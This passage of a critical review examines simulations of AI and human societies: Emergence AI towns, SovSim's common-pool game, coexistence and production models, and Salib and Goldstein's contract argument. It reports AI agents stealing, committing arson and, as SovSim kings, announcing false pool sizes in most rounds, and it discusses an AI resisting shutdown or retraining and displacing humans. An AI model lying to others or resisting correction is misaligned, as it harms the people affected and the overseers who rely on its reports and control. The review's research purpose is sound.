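A single run can show that an outcome is possible with these models and prompts, and its log may show how the outcome came about, but it can't show how likely the outcome is. Ten residents are not ten independent observations, because they react to each other. In the Grok town, one punch led to another within a minute, and a theft followed little more than an hour later. Differences between single runs could also be due to luck. If a town had an even chance of dying out, two runs with the same model would end differently half the time. The company's assurance about the repeats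 makes luck a less likely explanation for contrasts as large as ten survivors against none, but a reader would need the result of every run to judge the smaller ones.

The towns differed slightly in their prompts as well as their models, because each resident's prompt names the model that powers it. All the prompts list punching among the ways to gain influence, while calling it criminal. A later section covers how much such wording affects behaviour.

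### Did the Claude residents learn to steal?

Emergence AI's boldest claim is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The company infers this from the residents running on Claude, who committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the Claude-only town.

The evidence is three acts by one Claude resident, Kade, out of 4,122 actions. After Flora, who ran on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice. The other Claude resident committed no crimes. This looks more like retaliation against one arsonist than adoption of a local norm, but it does show that agents that commit no crimes among copies of the same model may commit them when they live with other models.

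The Grok residents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three residents in one run.

The paper also concludes that violations depend on the model and not on the resident's role. But two of the three Gemini residents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count, while the third, Anchor, committed only three. Anchor was the one whose role description recommended physical confrontation. Neither the model nor the role explains this difference, and it could be due to chance, since there was only one run.

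Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The company's report attributes this to the deaths of seven of the ten residents. Akkil and colleagues consider whether the residents had developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

### Where the humans are

No human was a member of any of these four societies. The two survival studies with energy treat their actors as AI systems, and Emergence AI tells every resident of its towns, in the prompt, that it is an advanced AI agent. Only Dave and colleagues include stand-ins for people, as consumers who follow fixed rules. But the AI systems in their market are products described by six numbers and make no decisions, and the companies that sell them are human institutions.

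A modeller could still calculate $I_H$ for this market by changing the consumers' needs and recording the companies' investment. That would measure consumers' influence over companies, which matters for how people fare as AI spreads, but not their influence over AI systems that act for themselves.

The other three studies are about how AI agents treat one another when resources are short. An agent that shares food with a copy of itself might not share with a slower human who can offer nothing in return, and one that attacks another program might spare a person. The ten survivors in the Claude town are therefore not evidence that people could live safely among such agents.

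The present towns have no human residents, so they can't be used to study some questions about mixed societies, such as how the towns' constitution would affect a human minority. A proposal passes if 70% of all residents vote for it, and residents can vote to remove one another. In a town of seven AI agents and three humans, the agents could remove every human without any human votes.

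## An experiment on a shared resource with one dominant agent

In the towns and energy worlds described above, each agent began with the same permissions as its neighbours. Abhilekh Borah's SovSim, released in May 2026 with the paper *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, puts one dominant agent among three weaker ones and lets all four draw on the same resource.

The resource is a common pool, like a fishery or a pasture. Many people can use it, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Each user gains by taking more, but together they can ruin the resource by taking too much.

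*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, an earlier simulation that tested language-model agents with equal power on this problem. It has three scenarios: a fishery, a pasture and pollution. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run has five copies of one model, which choose their harvests privately, and the resource collapses when it falls below 5 units. All but the most capable models failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%.

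### The rules

SovSim's four agents share a pool of 120 units for up to twelve rounds. If $P_t$ is the pool at the start of round $t$ and agent $i$ takes $z_i$, the amount left is

$$R_t = P_t - \sum_{i=1}^{4} z_i$$

What is left doubles, up to the original 120. If less than 12 is left, the pool collapses for good:

$$P_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(120,\ 2R_t) & \text{if } R_t \ge 12 \\ 0 & \text{if } R_t < 12 \end{cases}$$

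An agent's payoff for the round is

$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{R_t}{4}$$

Through the second term, every agent benefits from what remains in the pool without using it up, as people do from a standing forest. An agent who takes one more unit gains 1/3 and loses 1/4, for a net gain of 1/12, while each of the other three loses 1/4. The group would earn the most by taking nothing. A full pool stays full if the agents take no more than 60 units in total, or 15 each.

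There are four games. Everyone takes multiples of 3, and only the king can take more than 30.

| Game | Order of moves | Dominant agent's limit | What the others know about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | All four at once | No dominant agent | True size |
| Boss | Three workers, then the boss | 30 | True size |
| King | Three peasants, then the king | Everything left | True size |
| Misreporting king | King's announcement, three peasants, then the king | Everything left | Only what the king announces |

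The boss and the king choose last and have better information, because they first see exactly what each of the others took. The king also has a wider choice of actions.

### One round under a king

Suppose the pool is full and three peasants take 15 each. The king finds 75 left.

| King takes | King earns | Each peasant earns | Next round's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

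Taking everything earns the king 5 more in this round and nothing afterwards. If the peasants keep taking 15, a king who also takes 15 earns 240 over the twelve rounds. Taking 15 for eleven rounds and 75 in the last earns him 245. A king who empties the pool immediately earns only 25, so even a completely selfish king has good reason to wait.

The same reason still applies near the end of the game, even with much greedier peasants. Suppose only one round remains after this one, and the king expects every peasant to take the full 30 in it. If he takes 15 now, he earns 20 and the pool recovers to 120. He can then take the last 30 in the next round and earn another 10, for a total of 30, which is still more than 25.

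### Results for eleven models

Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. One model played all four agents in a run. The table shows how many of the five runs survived.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
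| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 (Fast) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Compared with the equal game, survival fell by an average of 34.5% under a boss, 72.7% under a king and 87.3% under a king who could misreport. (The abstract gives the last figure as "up to" 87.3%, but it is an average, and several models fell by 100%.)

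A run counts as surviving if the pool lasts until round 12, even if the agents then empty it, as they did in many runs. The equal Llama-3.3-70B agents earned a total of 920 in every run, which is what four agents earn if they take 15 each for eleven rounds and 30 each in the last. Taking more in the last round is sensible in a game with a known end.

GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in every king run. GPT-4o's king took a moderate amount for eleven rounds and about 75 in the twelfth, explaining that it no longer needed to think about regeneration. This is close to the selfish plan that earns 245. Gemini's king could have taken everything, but it exceeded an equal share of the sustainable harvest in only one round in twelve and mostly made up for its peasants, who exceeded their shares in every round.

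GPT-5's results depended strongly on the limit placed on the dominant agent. The pool survived every run under a boss but lasted an average of 3.8 rounds under a king. Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B went from five survivors under a boss to none under a king, who took everything in the first round.

Across the eleven models, Borah reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of the remaining pool that the leader takes and the number of rounds the pool lasts. Recomputing the correlation from each model's average over the three unequal games gives the same value, so it appears to be based on eleven data points. The correlation is also partly true by construction, because a leader who takes 100% of what remains ends the game. The share also doesn't measure who took most of the pool. A king who takes the last 30 units after his peasants have taken 90 has the same share, 100%, as one who takes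 the last 75 after they have taken 45. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for the claim that the most powerful agent largely determines the outcome.

### The king's announcements

In the fourth game, kings played by the six models that Borah examined in detail announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. The lying is less surprising given the prompt, in which the king learns that the announcement need not be true and is asked to explain his "strategy" for it. The peasants' prompt also includes a warning that the announcement may be false.

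The lies didn't measurably speed up the collapse. In a regression on 120 runs of these six models, a boss shortened the pool's life by an estimated 3.2 rounds and a king by 6.9. The option to misreport took off another 0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. But payoffs became more unequal, and kings took a larger share of what was left. Not all the lies were for personal gain. In one run, o3's king announced a pool of 80 when it was 120, presumably making the peasants more cautious, and then took nothing.

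### Power or poor planning?

If a selfish king does best by waiting, power and selfishness alone can't explain an early collapse. A fault in the planning, or in what the agents expected of each other, must also have contributed.

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of bad planning. In one run, its king found 78 units, worked out his payoff for the current round and took 72, judging the remaining 6 a reasonable amount for regeneration. Yet the same model answered all 50 questions correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable harvest. All six models tested also scored between 92% and 96% on questions where they chose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy. Borah infers that the leaders' behaviour causes the collapses, not faulty reasoning. But the tests show only that the models can plan when prompted to, not that they did so during the game, and this king's written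 reasoning suggests that he looked only one round ahead.

The prompts may be partly responsible. They give the number of months remaining, but they state the payoff only for "this month" and omit the rule that a pool below 12 collapses. Under the rules in the king's prompt, his 6 units would have doubled to 12.

Peasants contributed to the collapse too. With o3, o4-mini and often GPT-5, they reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each might as well take 30. One o4-mini peasant justified this by backward induction, working out the last round first and reasoning back from there. The conclusion is right for a single round but wrong for twelve, as the sum above shows. With one round still to come, a selfish king who finds 75 in the pool prefers to spare it, even if he expects the peasants to take all they can next time.

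However, once all three peasants have taken 30, only 30 is left for the king. If he leaves it, the pool grows to 60 and the peasants can take it all before his next turn, so he may as well empty it now. Fear of the king's power can ruin the pool before he uses that power. I think this is an effect of power, though it works through the peasants' expectations.

Power also determines how much damage a poor planner can do. GPT-4o-mini kept the pool from collapsing in all five runs with equal power, although it understood the future no better in them. If three citizens take 15 and the fourth takes 30, the pool shrinks to 90 and everyone can still correct the mistake, whereas a king's mistake can be final. The collapses are best explained by short-sighted decisions combined with a rule that lets one agent determine the outcome.

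GovSim suggests a way to separate the two. In one version, the prompt included a warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. An experimenter could give SovSim's king a similar reminder, along with the collapse threshold, without changing his power. If the pool then survived, planning was the larger part of the problem.

Unequal power can also go unnoticed in the survival figures when the dominant agent plans well. GPT-5's boss took about 30 each round while the workers took about 9 each. That leaves 63, so the pool recovers completely. The boss earns 25.75 a round, more than the king who takes 75, and does so eleven times before the final scramble. Each worker earns 18.75. These runs count as complete successes on survival, although the boss's income depends on the workers taking less.

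Another of the paper's measures, "efficiency", is even less useful. It is the amount the agents extract relative to the most they could sustainably take. In the equal game, GPT-5's agents scored 1.0 and GPT-4o's scored 0.81, but GPT-4o's agents earned more (1,052 against 925) because they took less.

### Tests of labels and temperature

A language model playing a king might act greedily because its training text describes greedy kings. To check this, Borah repeated the king game with the labels "Agent D" for the king and "Agent A" for the peasants. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in all five runs, and the leader took 98.3% of the remainder, up from 96.1% under the original labels. GPT-4o's pool still survived in all five runs, and its leader took 30.0%, up from 29.7%.

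This is good evidence that the word "king" doesn't explain these two results. But the two models are at opposite ends of the table, where a modest effect of the labels would be hard to see in the survival figures. A test on o3 or DeepSeek-V3.2, where only some of the king runs survived, would have been more sensitive.

The other test varied temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The main runs used a temperature of 0, which makes the output nearly deterministic. At 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents survived every run among equals and none with a king. Groups of GPT-4o agents survived all five king runs at 0.3, and four out of five at both 0.6 and 0.9.

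The low temperature reduces how much evidence five runs provide. Several models produced exactly the same payoff each time, including Gemini-3.1-Flash in all five king runs, which is closer to one repeated observation than to five separate ones.

### Human bosses and kings

SovSim adapts a laboratory experiment from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). The 280 participants, recruited at two American universities, played in 70 anonymous groups of four. Each group played one game, once. In the common-pool game, nine groups played as equals, eight had a boss and nineteen had a king. The other groups played equivalent games in which people started with private money and could contribute to a shared fund.

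The payoff formula was the same as SovSim's, but players had no later round to save for. A selfish player should therefore take as much as possible, so an emptied pool is not evidence that players failed to plan ahead. In the common-pool games, a king sharply reduced the amount left in the pool, while a boss made no significant difference (p = 0.71). First movers also left significantly less under a king than among equals.

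Borah compares these people with the models' first rounds and concludes that GPT-4o is closest to human kings, having taken 17.40 to their 18.16. This misreads the human data. Cox and colleagues plot a king's decision as 30 minus what he took, so 18.16 is the amount he took *beyond* 30. The figure of 13.41 that Borah gives as the human peasants' leftovers is also an average per peasant, not the total in the pool. (A king could hardly take 18.16 from a pool of 13.41.) With both figures converted, the comparison looks like this:

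| Players | Each peasant took | King found | King took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.6 | 70.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 84.0 | 17.4 |
| o3 | 19.8 | 60.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 73.2 | 25.8 |
| o4-mini | 27.0 | 39.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.8 | 75.6 | 72.6 |

Four of the six models' kings took less than the human kings did, and Llama-3.3-70B's came closest to the human amount. The models' kings had eleven more rounds to consider, while the human kings played only once, so the difference doesn't show that the models are kinder than people. A fair comparison would need models that play once or people who play twelve times.

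The private-money and common-pool versions of the human experiment had identical possible payoffs, and the peasants behaved much the same in both. Yet kings took an average of only 0.63 from the fund the peasants had built up in the private-money version, compared with 18.16 on the same scale in the common-pool version. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity, since a contribution looks generous and invites generosity in return, while taking from a common pool looks ungenerous. It is unknown whether language models, like the human kings, respond to how wealth came about as well as to how much there is, because SovSim has only the common-pool games.

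The simulation adds repeated rounds, in which the resource regrows, taking less now can leave more for later, and the ruler can lie about how much is left. Without these features, it could not have distinguished a king who plunders once from a boss who takes more than his share for eleven rounds.

### People under an AI king

No run of SovSim includes a human or mixes two models. GPT-4o's peasants faced GPT-4o's king, and each side's moderation may have suited the other. If that king had ruled the human peasants and still taken 17.4 units, about 53 would have remained and the pool would have recovered only to 106. The outcome after that would depend on how people respond to a machine that rules them, so the survival rates don't carry over to humans living with a stronger AI.

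The effect of the limit carries over better, as a conditional claim. If one agent moves last and can take everything, a single bad decision can destroy a resource that all the others depend on. A limit prevents this even if the agent is neither wise nor kind. It rescued the pool completely for GPT-5, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B, but not for GPT-4o-mini, whose boss could still wear the pool down by repeatedly taking the permitted 30. A limit for an AI system would have to account for how much everyone else needs to take, as well as how much the resource can lose at once.

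Some features of the game probably favor the weaker side more than reality would. The peasants move first and can take 90 of the 120 units before the king acts, whereas a faster AI might act before them. The king also gains from whatever remains, and he cannot move to another pool. If he could move every round to a new pool of 120 units, where three new peasants had each taken 15, he would earn 25 a round by emptying each pool, compared with 20 by staying at the first pool and preserving it. Even a king who planned perfectly would therefore empty one pool after another.

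## Which assumptions decide the outcome

SovSim's king has a reason to spare the pool only because he cannot move to another one. Other results above also depended on a single setting, such as the intensity of selection $\beta$ in Booker and colleagues' model, or what the foreign owner does with the licence fee in Wossnig's. Before trusting a simulation's outcome, a reader needs to know which inputs produce it and what evidence the modeller had for them.

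### An ending fixed in advance

Take a model with only two populations. It is an illustration and rests on no data. $H$ is the number of humans and $A$ the number of machines, each on a scale where 1 is the level that population would reach alone:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = H(1 - H - aA), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = rA(1 - A - bH)$$

Ecologists use equations of this form for species that compete for food. The number $a$ is the room that one unit of machines takes from humans, $b$ is the room that one unit of humans takes from machines, and $r$ is how fast machines multiply compared with humans. If both populations survive, change stops when both brackets equal zero, which happens at

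$$H^* = \frac{1-a}{1-ab}, \qquad A^* = \frac{1-b}{1-ab}$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Humans at the end | Machines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With $a = 1.2$, the formula gives a negative number of humans, so the two populations cannot coexist. Suppose that the machine population has reached 1 and only a few humans are left. The human population then grows at a rate of $1-a$. It recovers at 10% per unit of time if $a$ is 0.9, and shrinks at 20% if $a$ is 1.2. A modeller who sets $a$ above 1 and $b$ below 1 has therefore decided, before running the program, that humans will disappear. The graph of their decline shows only how long this takes.

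The growth rate $r$ doesn't change any of the outcomes in the table. Machines that multiply ten times as fast reach the same level sooner. But when $a$ and $b$ are both 1.5, either population can drive out the other, and the winner depends on the starting numbers and on $r$. Humans who start at 0.10 against machines at 0.08 win if $r = 1$ and disappear if $r = 2$. A parameter that makes no difference at some values of the other parameters may therefore still affect the outcome at others.

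Every row of the table also has a positive $a$, so machines can only harm humans. If $a$ is −0.5 and $b$ is still 0.5, humans settle at 1.2, more than they would reach alone. Testing more positive values of $a$ would not reveal this.

### What governance does in the coexistence equations

Somyajit Chakraborty of Shanghai Jiao Tong University allows for both help and harm in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*. Besides the four-variable simulation mentioned earlier, the paper contains a general model with a score $J$ that rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict. Society in this model always moves in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, and Chakraborty proves that $J$ never falls. The proof is correct, but it would work for any score, because the model assumes that society moves to raise it. The proof gives no reason to think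 that real societies behave this way.

The role of governance is easiest to see with a single variable $x$, say people's viability. Leaving out a term that matters mainly when $x$ is large, the model becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s - (q + g + k - m)\,x$$

where $s$ is outside support, $q$ is self-limitation, $g$ is governance, $k$ is conflict and $m$ is mutual benefit. If the bracket is positive, $x$ settles at $s/(q+g+k-m)$.

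One of the paper's formal results is that governance "enlarges the stability region", which follows from the plus sign in front of $g$. Conflict has the same sign, so by the same proof more conflict would also make society more stable. "Stable" here means that society returns to the same state after a disturbance, even if that state is bad. With $s = 1$, $q = 1$, $m = 0.5$ and neither governance nor conflict, $x$ settles at 2. Adding 0.5 of either governance or conflict lowers that level to 1 and doubles the speed at which $x$ returns to it.

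Chakraborty describes the simulation's equations in words: mutual benefit raises human viability and AI development, governance reduces conflict and helps recovery, and conflict acts as a penalty. Removing governance was therefore likely to make outcomes worse, and the open question was by how much. Besides the index of domination described earlier, he reports a coexistence index, which is high if humans, AI and governance all do well and conflict stays low.

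| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty concludes from the last row that too much governance is also harmful. But excessive governance here means holding back AI development, and a society with little AI gets a low coexistence index by definition, even if its people are content. The rise in conflict supports his conclusion better because it doesn't depend on how the index is defined. Human viability on its own would be a more useful measure for readers who care mainly about humans.

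Other results would be hard to guess from the signs in the equations. Of the 1,225 combinations of starting values mentioned earlier, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI, and 7.0% in a state where both sides gained little and could not get out. The starting level of AI mattered much more than the starting level of governance. With the other settings held fixed, stronger mutual benefit on the AI side helped coexistence up to a point, beyond which it led to domination by AI.

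Like Chen's 14%, these percentages are shares of the values sampled, not probabilities, so a grid with fewer high starting values of AI would contain less domination. The paper's main theorem, which gives conditions under which every starting point leads to the same equilibrium, also does not cover the sweep. Chakraborty calls the experiments tests of internal consistency, not measurements of real societies.

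### Ten formulas for production

Economists make a similar choice when they pick a production function, a formula for how humans and machines combine to produce output. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) compares ten production functions to see whether AGI could replace humans in each. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. He finds that it could replace humans in four of the functions under certain conditions and could not in another four, while in the remaining two it depends on the settings.

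A smaller calculation shows why the formula matters so much. One unit of human labour works with machines, whose number rises from 1 to 100. Labour and machines have equal weight, and each earns what its last unit adds to output.

| How humans and machines combine | Output | Human share of income | Human income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each can do the other's work | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas: each can partly replace the other | 10 | 50% | 5 |
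| CES with $\rho = -1$: each is a poor replacement | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| Leontief: fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries | 1 | 100% | 1 |

(CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and a higher $\rho$ makes it easier to replace one input with another. The linear formula is the case $\rho = 1$.)

With one machine, humans earn 0.5 under the linear, Cobb-Douglas and CES formulas. With a hundred machines, they still earn 0.5 under the linear formula but earn 5 under Cobb-Douglas. This difference comes entirely from the formula. Choosing between the formulas requires evidence on how easily machines replace people in real work.

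Stiefenhofer also simulates a "power shift", the share of income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital. In the Cobb-Douglas case this share is

$$S = \frac{\beta + \delta}{\alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the exponents of human labour and human-owned capital, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are those of their AGI counterparts. He keeps the human exponents at 0.55 and 0.40 and raises the AGI exponents from 0.30 to 0.85 and from 0.35 to 0.75. The share must therefore rise from 41% to 63%. The simulation adds nothing to this, because the shift is already in the list of settings. The final exponents also add up to 2.55, so paying every input what its last unit contributes would cost 2.55 times what the economy produces.

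Two entries in his comparison need correcting. He says that AGI can replace humans under Cobb-Douglas, but output under that formula is zero without human labour. He also treats CES with $\rho$ close to 0 as strict complements, in which humans stay indispensable. In standard theory, that limit is Cobb-Douglas, and strict complements require $\rho$ to approach minus infinity. Some of the listed safeguards, such as making humans more productive than AGI in the linear formula, depend on facts about technology that a law can't simply set. These errors don't affect the comparison's main lesson, that AGI dominance follows from only some of the formulas.

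### Can an agreement bind the stronger side?

None of these equations includes the ability to make a promise. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that enforceable promises could determine whether humans and AGI end up in violent conflict. They consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and are at least moderately powerful.

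Under present law, such a system is a company's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch the first one off or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives humans a further reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which to attack is to defect. The following payoffs are illustrative:

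| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3 each | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

They reject several obvious remedies. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it if it expects to be shut down anyway. A right not to be switched off would make the AI more secure only by making humans less secure, and humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AI became more capable. A pact not to attack would be unenforceable because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

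One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans might then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each such trade leaves both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end all future trades.

Let $V$ be the value of all that future trade to each side, so that peace is worth $3+V$. If $V = 5$, a side that expects peace gets 8 by keeping it and 5 by attacking, and peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one too, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Holding back is worthwhile as long as the other side's probability of attacking is below

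$$\frac{V-2}{V-1}$$

which is 75% for $V = 5$ and 33% for $V = 2.5$. If $V$ is below 2, holding back is never worthwhile. The value must also be high enough for both sides. If only humans gain enough from trade, the AI attacks, and humans who foresee this do the same.

The argument therefore requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both parties even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can do 1 of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does. If it instead gives a person 5 units of research per repair, both gain.

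This shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than taking the other side's resources. If the energy and land that keep the person alive could run another copy of the AI, taking them would yield 100 units of research an hour, compared with a gain of 5 from the repair. The likely losses from a fight might still deter a moderately powerful AI, but a much stronger one might take the resources while losing little.

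Even small contracts with an AI need a court that can make it pay. In an agent-based simulation, the program often fills this role without the modeller noticing. When two actors agree on a price, the code transfers the money, so neither can break the agreement. The modeller has in effect added a court more powerful than any of the actors.

One could replace this with a court of limited strength. Suppose that an AI gains 3 by breaking a contract and loses 6 if the court prevails, which happens with probability

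$$p = \frac{\text{strength of the court}}{\text{strength of the court} + \text{strength of the AI}}$$

With the same legal rights, the AI loses 1.8 on average by breaking the contract if the court is four times as strong as the AI, but gains 1.8 if the AI is four times as strong as the court. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights would not remove every route to catastrophe, and the calculation supports this. The rights are most likely to help while humans can still enforce the contracts or have something the AI needs.

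### Does society push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment and a 2025 scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He argues that the only feedback in both accounts makes matters worse. People lose their jobs, their influence and their trust in institutions, but never organise effectively against the cause.

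Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people have repeatedly shaped how technologies developed and spread. Organised opposition could slow AI down or provoke a countermovement. Countries could adopt it at very different speeds. Beliefs could also matter whether or not they are true, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. His term "social singularity" refers to a break in society that people bring about because they expect radically advanced AI, possibly before it exists. He does credit technology-driven scenarios with identifying physical limits and likely paths of technical progress.

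People who are losing power may be less able to resist, because resistance depends on that power. A strike, for example, hurts an employer only if the employer needs the workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may remove that need, in which case people may become angrier while their protests achieve less.

The two-population model can represent both positions. Add resistance $R$, with strength $c$, to the equation for machines:

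$$\frac{dA}{dt} = rA(1 - A - bH - cR)$$

Two versions of resistance use the same values as the case in which humans disappear, $a = 1.2$, $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$. In one, resistance grows with what humans have lost, so $R = 1-H$. In the other, humans also need means to resist, so $R = H(1-H)$.

| Form of resistance | Strength $c$ | Humans at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on losses | 0.5 | 0.40 |
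| Depends on losses and means | 0.5 | 0 |
| Depends on losses and means | 2 | 0.72 or 0 |

In the last row, humans keep 0.72 if they start at 0.9 and the machines at 0.1. If humans start at 0.05 and the machines at 0.9, humans disappear because the few who remain can do too little. Jedlička is therefore right that leaving out resistance can decide the outcome, but including it doesn't guarantee that humans survive. The outcome depends mainly on whether people can still resist by the time they see a reason to. He treats his historical examples mainly as aids to thinking, and they don't supply a value for $c$.

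### Ranking the assumptions

When a model has dozens of settings, nobody can work through them all by hand. A common tool for ranking them is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output $Y$ and an input $X$, it is

$$S_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate the index for $X$, the modeller fixes $X$ at one value and averages $Y$ over everything else, then repeats this for the other values of $X$. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of $Y$. An index of 0.9 means that differences in $X$ alone account for 90% of the variance in $Y$.

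Suppose that in the original two-population model $a$ is either 0.5 or 0.9 and $b$ is either 0 or 0.5, with equal chances. The final number of humans is then:

| | $b = 0$ | $b = 0.5$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| $a = 0.9$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The variance of the four results is 0.0532. The two row averages have a variance of 0.0489, so the index of $a$ is 0.92. The column averages have a variance of 0.0039, so the index of $b$ is 0.07. The remaining 0.01 comes from the interaction between $a$ and $b$. The growth rate $r$ has an index of 0 for the final number of humans, though it would affect when the population reached that number.

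The ranking depends on the ranges. If $a$ can only be 0.5 or 0.6, its index falls to 0.25 and $b$'s rises to 0.75, although the equations haven't changed. A modeller who is overconfident about an assumption and gives it a narrow range will therefore find that it hardly matters.

An input may also affect the outcome only in combination with another. Suppose that humans and machines each drive on the left or the right, with equal chances, and crash if they choose different sides. Each group's choice has an index of 0, because the average number of crashes is the same whether that group chooses left or right, yet the two choices together determine whether they crash. A second version of the index, the total-effect index, includes such combined effects.

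Varying a model's parameters doesn't test the structure of its equations. For the coexistence index, Chakraborty reports importance values of 0.241 for the strength of mutual benefit on the human side, 0.227 for its strength on the AI side, 0.215 for conflict arising from asymmetry, and 0.179 for a governance setting. He doesn't name the method behind these values in his results section, but whichever he used, he varied numbers within equations in which governance restrains conflict. If AI companies captured the government and used it to protect their advantage, the equations would be different, and changing the numbers in the present ones might not reproduce that case.

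Modellers can also treat a model's structure as an input if they program the alternatives. In the production example, suppose the formula is either linear or Cobb-Douglas and the number of machines is either 50 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. Human income is 0.5 under the linear formula with either number of machines, and 3.54 or 5 under Cobb-Douglas. The formula then has an index of 0.93 and the number of machines an index of 0.04. If the modeller had used only Cobb-Douglas, the number of machines would have had an index of 1. The 0.93 depends on treating the two formulas as equally likely, and it doesn't account for formulas that nobody has programmed.

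## Calibration and validation when the society does not yet exist

Sensitivity analysis can show which assumptions most affect a model's results, but modellers need data to test whether those assumptions are true. They use some of the data for calibration, which means choosing settings that make the model agree with observations. They use the rest for validation, which means checking that the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose. Nobody has data on a society in which artificial agents hold lasting power over humans, but modellers can still test parts of such a model, and the first few checks need no data.

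### Describing, checking and rebuilding the program

A reader can't judge a model without knowing exactly what its program does. Ecologists developed a standard format for describing agent-based models, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) divides a description into seven elements. The examples in the last column are for a mixed society.

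| Element | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question, and the observed patterns by which to judge the model | How much people use AI at work |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Types of actor, what varies between them, length of a round | Wealth, skill and permitted actions on each side |
| Process overview and scheduling | Who does what, and in what order | Whether machines see the humans' choices before they move |
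| Design concepts | Eleven general points, such as what emerges from the actors' decisions | Whether human losses emerge or the modeller imposed them |
| Initialization | The state at the start | Who owns the machines |
| Input data | Outside data that drive the run | A fixed curve for the advance of automation |
| Submodels | Every rule in full | How a person decides to obey, resist or leave |

A typical description takes five to ten pages, and another researcher should be able to rebuild the model from it. Grimm and colleagues admit that many descriptions are too sloppy for this, because modellers tend to write down the story they have in mind. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." Hu and colleagues' training subsidy, which no simulated worker ever receives, illustrates this difference. With language-model agents, the description must also include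 the complete prompts, the exact language-model version and its temperature, because together these make up the decision rule.

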